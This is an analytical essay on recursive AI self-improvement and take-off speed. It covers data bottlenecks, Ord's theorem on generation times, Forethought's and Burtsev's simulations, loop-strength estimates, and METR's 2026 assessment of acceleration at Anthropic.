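AI can write new training data, and this works well where a program can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a model that produces many mathematics problems and keeps only those whose solutions pass a check. Smaller models can also learn from a larger model's output. Epoch AI's article mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Copying a larger model reduces the compute needed to reach an existing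 level of ability, but it doesn't by itself improve the best models.

Companies build reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the result. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them, told Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint. For example, an environment for training models to resist attacks needs skilled attackers to design its tasks, and there are few to hire. He said that building environments too fast will "just produce slop".

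Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to overcome a shortage of training data by learning from far fewer examples. Humans show this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The researcher Tom Reed replies that some of the data doesn't exist yet. Even if every employee of a chip factory recorded and narrated their work, he thinks an AI would need months of recordings and several attempts to learn from them. Davidson's argument is stronger for software research, where experiments produce the data, and Reed's is stronger for factories and long-term planning. Scarce data could therefore delay the hardware loops more than the software loop.

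### Lambert's argument from friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving itself but expects much of the effort to go to waste. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, for three reasons. Agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Extra agents add less and less, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. And people will keep deciding which projects get the expensive compute.

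Lambert's main worry is that each extra agent will add less than the one before. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job gets when it is split among computers. If 90% of the job can run in parallel, 100 machines finish it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of machines can do it more than ten times as fast.

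When Lambert made a similar case earlier, a reader on Interconnects replied that human supervision may not be needed for long. The reader argued that once AI can do all the engineering in AI research, people might need only about five more years to build AI that can do the rest, including coming up with the tasks. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. But Epoch AI points out that the tools for dividing and combining work can improve, and teams of agents that coordinate themselves are an early example.

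Friction also has to grow to stop a loop from accelerating. In the simplest growth equation, losing half of all research effort to friction halves k but leaves p unchanged. Everything takes twice as long, but the loop still accelerates if r is well above 1. Repetition among agents is a more serious problem, because it lowers λ as their number rises. Lambert gives good reasons to expect this but doesn't measure it, and the size of the effect probably depends on how different a laboratory can make its AI researchers.

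## How the speed of self-modification changes take-off

An AI has to finish one improvement before using it to make the next, so self-improvement happens in steps. Take-off speed depends on how long each step takes and how much it improves the AI.

### Generation time and doubling time

Generation time is how long one turn of the loop takes, from one improved system to the next. Doubling time is how long capability takes to double. If a turn takes time T and raises capability from A₁ to A₂, then

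doubling time = T / log₂(A₂/A₁)

A laboratory that doubles its models' efficiency every six months therefore has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every year.

Doubling time can fall while generation time stays the same. Suppose the second laboratory's yearly gains grow from fourfold to 16-fold and then to 256-fold. Its doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to six weeks, and could keep falling towards zero. But each generation still takes a year, so after ten years the laboratory has built only ten new models. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, that generation time has been neglected and that it largely determines how explosive a take-off can be.

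### What the fastest loops leave unchanged

The loops that could improve AI differ greatly in length. Ord roughly estimates that redesigning the program around a model takes seconds, designing better pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits on chips, takes decades. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a training run takes about three months and that major releases come one to two years apart. The table combines these estimates with examples from earlier sections. Its figure for chip design is only a rough guess.

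| What the loop changes | Time for one turn | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's program or notes | Seconds to hours | The model's weights |
| Post-training | A week or more | The model's size and pretraining |
| Pretraining | Three months to two years | The chips |
| Chip design | Probably a year or more | The factories |
| Factories | Three to five years | The basic way of making chips |
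| Lithography | Decades | |

The shortest self-modification loops change the least in an AI system. Ord thinks an agent that kept redesigning its own program might make some progress, but would probably stall quickly if its model stayed the same. This fits the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose best agent improved further with a newer model. However, an agent with good tests might avoid this limit by building up a library of programs.

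If each model can be improved only so far by reprogramming, the time it takes to train new models largely sets the overall pace. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to train a new model, and its agents then spend a week improving the program around it. Cutting that week to an hour would shorten the whole cycle by less than 4%. To speed up take-off much more, AI would have to shorten the training of new models or find improvements that don't need new models.

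### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's main example of growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite is

dA/dt = A·log A

which has the solution

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

where A₀ is the starting level. If A starts at 10 and t is in years, A reaches about 520 after one year, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three.

Growth could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A. Ord accepts that this is a delicate case, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily slow growth to an ordinary exponential or less.

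Growth of this kind becomes much more likely when improvement happens in steps. Take dA/dt = A², starting from 1. As a continuous process, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the AI can use its gains only at the end of each unit, the rule becomes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

and A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The numbers soon become enormous, but no step produces an infinite one.

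Ord's theorem gives the exact condition for infinity. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth turn and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Then A becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if

Σ Tₙ < ∞ and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞

In words, the times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one.

The proof has three cases. If the times have no finite total, the AI completes only finitely many turns by any date, so A has grown by only a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many turns. But if the times add up to, say, four years and the gains have no finite total, A passes every level before the four years are up.

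So generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit, but times of 1/n^1.01 shrink just fast enough. The gain from each generation doesn't have to grow, and can even shrink as 1/n.

Ord uses two extreme loops to show how sharp this condition is. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second becomes infinite in finite time. But if both start at 1, the first passes 10^600 after about two units of time, while the second has gained only about 500 after 100 units and becomes infinite shortly after that. For anyone living through a take-off, how far capability rises in the first few years could therefore matter much more than whether the equation ends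 in infinity.

The theorem also implies that an explosion is hard to recognise from data. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite. Ord points out that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the entire future curve, so measurements over a limited period can't show whether it will. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

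### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which each generation takes less time than the last. As Ord retells it, AI takes over the work of making computers faster and runs on the computers it improves. Each doubling of computer speed therefore halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the following ones take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. These times add up to 48 months, so the AI would become infinitely fast after four years.

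Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but each later one takes a month instead of 0.75 months, 0.375 months and so on. Growth is then exponential. The table shows the effect of this minimum.

| Shortest possible doubling | Increase in speed after five years |
|---|---|
| Six months | 64-fold |
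| Three months | 512-fold |
| One month | 262,000-fold |
| One week | 10^18-fold |
| No minimum | Infinite after four years |

All five cases are identical for the first three and a half years. Their later differences come entirely from how short a generation can get, and nobody would have needed to find that limit in those first years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations of computers could fit into a finite time even without an exponential speed-up. If the first generation takes two years and the nth is n² times as fast as the first, the total is about 3.3 years. If the nth is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit. Neither calculation accounts for chip improvements getting harder to find.

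### Can training get shorter?

A common objection to a fast take-off is that a new model takes months to train, however quickly AI finds better algorithms. Forethought replies that a lab can use some of its progress to shorten training. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the lab can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time.

By Forethought's central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because one doubling is used to halve the training time. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer but doesn't stop. The effect is bigger in extreme scenarios, where retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

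A simple simulation gave longer delays. It starts just after AI has taken over the research, with software doubling roughly every month, about ten times faster than when Forethought made the estimate. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the equations.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
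|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The bottom row also assumes faster progress at the start. Its delays are longer than 20% because the simulation begins with long training runs even though software is already improving very quickly. If AI took over research gradually, laboratories would probably have shortened their training runs by then. Retraining would therefore cause a longer delay if AI took over research suddenly.

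The reply depends on training continuing to get shorter. Forethought notes that retraining could slow progress much more if laboratories can't divide training among enough chips, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. However, laboratories can make a model run more efficiently, or improve it after pretraining, without retraining it from scratch. Forethought left these gains out of its calculation and thinks they could allow a very fast take-off.

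### Two limits and four phases

A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can grow, but not how high it can go. Growth then becomes linear if each generation adds a fixed amount of capability, or exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds exponential growth quite plausible. Adding a ceiling on capability would give a take-off with four phases.

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at roughly the human pace.
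2. AI does more and more of the work, so generations get shorter and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generations are as short as they can get. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Growth keeps speeding up only in the second phase. A model fitted to that phase could be accurate for a while and then fail badly, first because generations stop getting shorter and later because capability nears the ceiling.

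Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, which could lie at very different heights.

| Ceiling | Why capability might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict every chaotic system |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
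| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its compute |
| Training data | Some skills depend on information that nobody has recorded |
| The AI that started the process | Its own limitations may stop it from finding the next improvement |

Writers sometimes assume that an intelligence explosion would end only at the first of these ceilings, with an almost perfectly rational machine. Ord thinks it could end well below that. If so, two self-improving systems might level off at different heights because they started with different algorithms or data. Some ceilings could also move. For example, a new type of chip would raise the third, and growth could resume.

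### A delay inside the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes the wait for a better model in the growth equation itself. Whether an improvement leads to larger ones depends on

R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of research, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and the denominator, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress alone doesn't show that a loop has become self-amplifying.

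The delay, τ, limits how quickly that amplification can happen. However fast the research is, the effect of an improvement can't grow at a rate above

ln R / τ

which means that it can grow at most R-fold per delay. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the most it can grow is 2.25-fold a year. With a one-month delay, it could grow 130-fold.

Burtsev then simulates a loop with a six-month delay and a fixed ceiling. He places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) 80% of the way.

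| Strength of feedback, a | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The figures in the table are only illustrative, because Burtsev chose 24 years for the first row to match expert surveys that gave dates around 2050, and nobody has measured the value of a. But they show that feedback can shorten the second interval far more than the first. When a is 0.5, the loop saves more than 20 years on the way to superintelligence, even though R stays below 1 throughout.

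In the last row, the AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less time than one delay, because research during those five months benefits from systems built before the AI reached human level. A long generation time therefore doesn't guarantee a long warning after AI reaches human level.

A shorter delay doesn't always bring a faster take-off. In another of Burtsev's simulations, closed laboratories with a delay of about four months took 6.1 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. Laboratories that shared their improvements took 2.8 years, although their delay was six months and they put less effort into research. None of the sharing laboratories could have sustained amplification alone, but each benefited from the others' improvements.

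Burtsev adds a hardware limit. He supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of human-level AI. If the world has twice the compute that human-level AI needs when it arrives, supply must still grow 50-fold. At 47% a year, the growth rate that memory supply might allow for yearly chip additions, this would take about ten years. That is soon enough to avoid a delay where a is 3. Where a is 15, the software would be ready in less than six months, but the chips would take most of a decade longer.

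### Simulating a take-off on fixed hardware

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate what software could do if the supply of chips stopped growing. Their simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The results depend mainly on three numbers, which the simulation draws at random from wide ranges.

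| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r, for AI labour alone | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |

A fourth number, which measures how much researchers gain from working in parallel, affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily to zero.

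How far software can improve is the most uncertain of these. Forethought estimates that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take about 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. This suggests that AI could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain, though the figure could be anywhere from 100 to a million.

Forethought then adds four to ten powers of ten, because the brain is probably far from the best possible learner. The brain gets little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant material and can't copy knowledge directly from other brains. Gains this large would far exceed any on record. The largest that Forethought cites is a 100-fold rise in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years.

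The simulation's results are in years of AI progress at recent rates, with software and hardware combined. Three years of progress means about a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress, so six years of software progress count as three years overall. For comparison, the last column of the table shows what the same range of initial speed-ups would produce if the pace then stayed constant and software had no limit.

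| Progress | Time taken | Chance in the simulation | Chance at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same in both columns because runs that slow down or approach the limit roughly offset runs that accelerate. These results therefore mostly reflect the guess about the initial speed-up. Acceleration matters much more for the chance of a very large jump within four months.

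For the initial speed-up, Forethought cites a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply that software progress would become about ten times faster. A simple economic formula gave 15 times. Forethought lowered its median estimate to eight times because less capable AI might already have found the easier improvements.

The strongest challenge is to the simulation's assumption that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute for experiments is exactly 1. If it were 0.5, with equal weights on the two, no amount of extra labour could double research effort without more compute. The initial speed-up would then be below the bottom of Forethought's range, and most of the dramatic results would disappear.

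The estimate of r is also open to dispute. It starts at 1.4, a figure from research on image recognition. Forethought doubles this because better training makes AI smarter as well as more efficient, then adds a further 45% for improvements made after pretraining. Forethought then lowers the result to 1.2 to account for fixed hardware and for improvements getting harder to find. Without the two increases, the same reductions would leave r at about 0.4, the bottom of the range.

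Forethought reports that the economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in algorithms. Forethought itself expects a gain of at least several powers of ten, but its case relies heavily on the comparison with the brain.

Two other objections make less difference. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining, the chance of three years of progress in one year stayed at 57%. When they assumed that AI would take over research gradually, it was 59%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 17% to 32%. They attribute this rise to assuming higher returns and more distant limits for the earlier starting point. They add that the supply of chips would probably keep growing, which would add to the progress from software.

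### Fast or slow, high or low

Self-improvement can be fast or slow, and it can plateau at a low or high level, which gives four combinations. Suppose, for example, that AI doubles in efficiency either every month or every year, and levels off after either a 100-fold or a ten-billion-fold gain.

| | Ceiling at 100 times today's level | Ceiling at ten billion times |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | 7 months | 2.8 years |
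| Doubles every year | 7 years | 33 years |

Capability could quickly rise to a low plateau if agents mostly rewrote their own programs, or if better algorithms soon needed more chips to be useful. The rise would still be a shock, because a 100-fold gain in effective compute is about two years of recent progress.

AI capability could rise slowly to a high plateau if most gains had to wait for new chips and factories. People would then have decades to adapt to an AI that ended up far more capable than they are.

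A fast rise to a high plateau is closest to what Good had in mind. For the first few months, nobody could tell it apart from a fast rise to a low plateau by watching capability alone. If capability rose slowly to a low plateau, self-improvement would look much like ordinary technical progress that eventually levelled off.

If the argument for an early plateau is right, it rules out the two high ceilings but not a fast rise, which can cause trouble even if growth never accelerates. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then holds it at that speed. The growth curve would have the same shape as before, but each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. A government that took two years to pass a law on AI would be regulating systems 20 years more advanced than those that existed when it started.

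## How strong the loop is in 2026

Take-off speed depends on how much each gain in AI speeds up the next. By 2026 AI companies had published enough about their own research for economists to try to estimate this. The loop has a little over half the strength it would need to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, based on the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use. But several of those figures are very uncertain, and changing one of them can reverse the result.

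### Why one point has to be worth 15%

In one turn of the loop, better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They set the last term, the number of ECI points gained from a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute, at 6.5. The middle term then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

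Nobody has measured the middle term directly. For a rough figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives

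ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. A 10% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further improvement of about 5.6%, then 3.2%, and so on. The gains would shrink toward zero and total about 23%.

A loop below the threshold can still greatly speed up progress while staff and chips are growing. The same equations imply that a loop of strength 0.56 would eventually make capability grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, since 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3. Evidence that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress therefore doesn't show that the loop could continue on a fixed supply of chips.

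### Doubts about the fourfold figure

The fourfold gain comes from a staff survey in Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely an overestimate.

Anthropic did not explain what it meant by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a simple interpretation: if every technical employee could do four hours' work in one, the company could lose AI and be no worse off. Few people seem to believe that AI had helped that much by April.

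Surveys of this kind have also been unreliable. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The survey asked separately about speed and value, which can differ a lot. An engineer who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours has worked 12 times as fast, but has gained little if the chart wasn't worth two hours.

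Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. In a 2025 trial, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, newer tools seem to speed them up, but the original trial's method is no longer reliable.

Even if the fourfold figure is correct, it overstates the gain in research, because labour is only one input. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest. Making every researcher four times as productive on the same chips would then multiply research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That gain is equivalent to 3% per ECI point, a fifth of what the threshold requires.

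The 9% figure may also be too low, because it is an average over 16 points and the earliest probably added very little. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the gains are rising, the latest point could add much more than the average.

### How the result changes with each input

The table changes one input at a time and keeps Cunningham and colleagues' values for the others. The loop sustains its own acceleration if its strength is above 1.

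| Change | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, as for small models | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| Each 2.7-fold rise in compute adds 4 ECI points | 25% | 9% | 0.35 |
| Researchers became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
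| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

Only one change, using the 2026 estimate for all stages of training, takes the loop's strength above the threshold of 1. That result assumes that research effort only triples each year. If effort grows by more than about 3.7-fold a year, the strength falls below 1 again, so the result is not enough to conclude that AI has already reached self-sustaining acceleration.

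Effort may well be growing that fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because running AI was probably still a small part of research spending and their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024. But if running AI made up 5% of spending and kept growing at that rate for a year, while every other input tripled, research effort would grow about 4.5-fold.

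The figure of 6.5 may also be too high for a laboratory whose stock of chips has stopped growing, since many past improvements helped mainly at larger scale.

In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham, who helped write it, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could cut an acceleration short, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

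### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR measured more directly how fast Anthropic's models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked with the company's internal data, and METR published its report on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying it had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and code output. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

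Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic invited METR to make the assessment while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for such work, although Anthropic and other companies give it free access to their models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the process began earlier in the year because the company expected progress to speed up.

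METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this estimate very uncertain. Other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

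Even if AI doubled the pace, the doubling could still have depended on a growing supply of chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also needs chips to run its AI assistants and the experiments they help to design.

METR says its estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen recently and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical use. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reproduces these reasons in German.

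Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Its researchers also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

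The published report is therefore mostly expert judgement, supported by one measurement that readers can see. The report contradicts what METR had expected, which is a point in its favour. Before seeing the data, METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress has relied on growing compute.

### Why Anthropic had reported less than a doubling

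Anthropic had reached a more cautious conclusion shortly before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic described research in its August risk report as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold speed-up from AI. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

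The estimates differ partly because they include different models. The system card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, which finished training between July and October, so at least one may have finished too late to be included in the Opus 5.5 card.

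The two organisations also measured different things. METR's 1.9 covers all the acceleration, while Anthropic's test counts only the part that AI caused. If AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times its earlier level, which is still less than double. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's confidence interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. METR's measurement is therefore consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, but it is also consistent with AI having already more than doubled the pace.

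After reading the report and Anthropic's safety policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish has promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis and an account of where the company stands against its policy.

### What the laboratories' own figures measure

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their work AI does, the best known being the share of code it writes. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. This shows that engineers trust Claude to write most of their code, but not how much, if at all, research has sped up.

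The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled. Suppose, for illustration, that research output depends equally on coding and on everything else, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between them. Eight times as much code would then multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding had a weight of only one-third, output would double.

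Kwa assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. But AI often writes longer code than a person would, and because code now takes less effort to write, people are more likely to build things they would once have skipped. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, a more productive researcher may still have to wait for chips.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. The rise is probably the clearest public sign that AI is taking over whole tasks. But companies usually hand over the easiest tasks first, so that share of the work may have produced a smaller share of the progress.

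Results on particular skills are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than humans 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. Recent models also tend to beat people at optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, when the people have between 8 and 40 hours. But the models often fail at complex debugging. We would expect this pattern if AI produced growth spurts.

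OpenAI's 100-fold rise in coding inference is less dramatic than it looks because it is a rise in a share, which can't exceed 100% and so must have started at 1% or less. The rise does show that OpenAI thought AI researchers were worth a lot of scarce computing power. This is more convincing than a survey answer because the company could have used those chips for experiments. But the rise measures the resources put into research, which a company could greatly increase without getting much better results.

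The most extreme figure comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. In October, those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

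### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain an intelligence explosion. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, this would be a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The strength is 0.19 in the case where labour makes up a third of research effort, so a shortfall this large is plausible even to someone who accepts the fourfold productivity gain.

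METR's measurement is the strongest evidence against Naam's estimate. With staff and chips growing steadily, a loop with a strength of 0.1 could speed up progress by at most 11%, and one with a strength of 0.2 by at most 25%. METR's figures suggest that AI has sped it up by about 70%, which would require a strength of at least 0.41. Naam's estimate would fit only the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast overall and AI accounts for a factor of about 1.24.

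Naam could reply that the speed-up is temporary. If most of a company's researchers learn to use agents in the same year, research effort jumps once, and progress can briefly be faster than the loop could sustain. It would then slow as the remaining problems got harder. One year of data can't rule this out, but a pace that stayed doubled for several years would be hard to explain if the loop were that weak.

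The loop may also be getting stronger. If the self-reported productivity gain doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's latest internal model, and the two are five ECI points apart, then each point would have raised productivity by about 14%, close to the 15% threshold. Both the polls and the five-point gap are too uncertain to show that the loop has reached the threshold, but the result is a reason to keep measuring.

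A strength of 0.41 would still be less than half the strength required for self-sustaining acceleration. If METR's estimate is right, Naam is probably wrong about the size of the shortfall but may be right that there is one.

### What forecasts assume about resources

In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%.

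A large enough increase in chip supply could cause this acceleration without any self-improvement, and a chip shortage could prevent it even if AI made algorithms improve much faster. The question didn't specify the chip supply, so each forecaster had to make their own assumption about it.

Progress at Anthropic may already be close to this rate. The capabilities of leading models began to rise almost twice as fast in about April 2024, and METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's present pace with a period mostly after that change. Multiplying the two increases gives a pace more than three times that of the years before April 2024. The comparison is rough because it mixes an industry trend with one company's results, and the pace would have to last for two years to count. Still, it suggests that 8% was too low.

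At least one later forecast also seems too low. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research vary by several years.

| Forecaster | Forecast | How it treats resources |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year | Extends a trend, so it assumes that resources keep up |
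| Jack Clark of Anthropic | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI able to build its successor alone | Gives a probability for an ability, with no separate figure for chips |
| Thomas Kwa | 99% of AI research and development automated in about 2032 | Uses a growth model with eight parameters |

Todd's forecast, which thezvi quotes, extrapolates the rising share of research that Claude leads. Kwa's forecast comes from a February 2026 METR note and uses a simplified version of a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of a very fast take-off. In thezvi's view, METR's estimate for Anthropic puts actual progress several months ahead of that scenario, though this does not confirm the rest of it.

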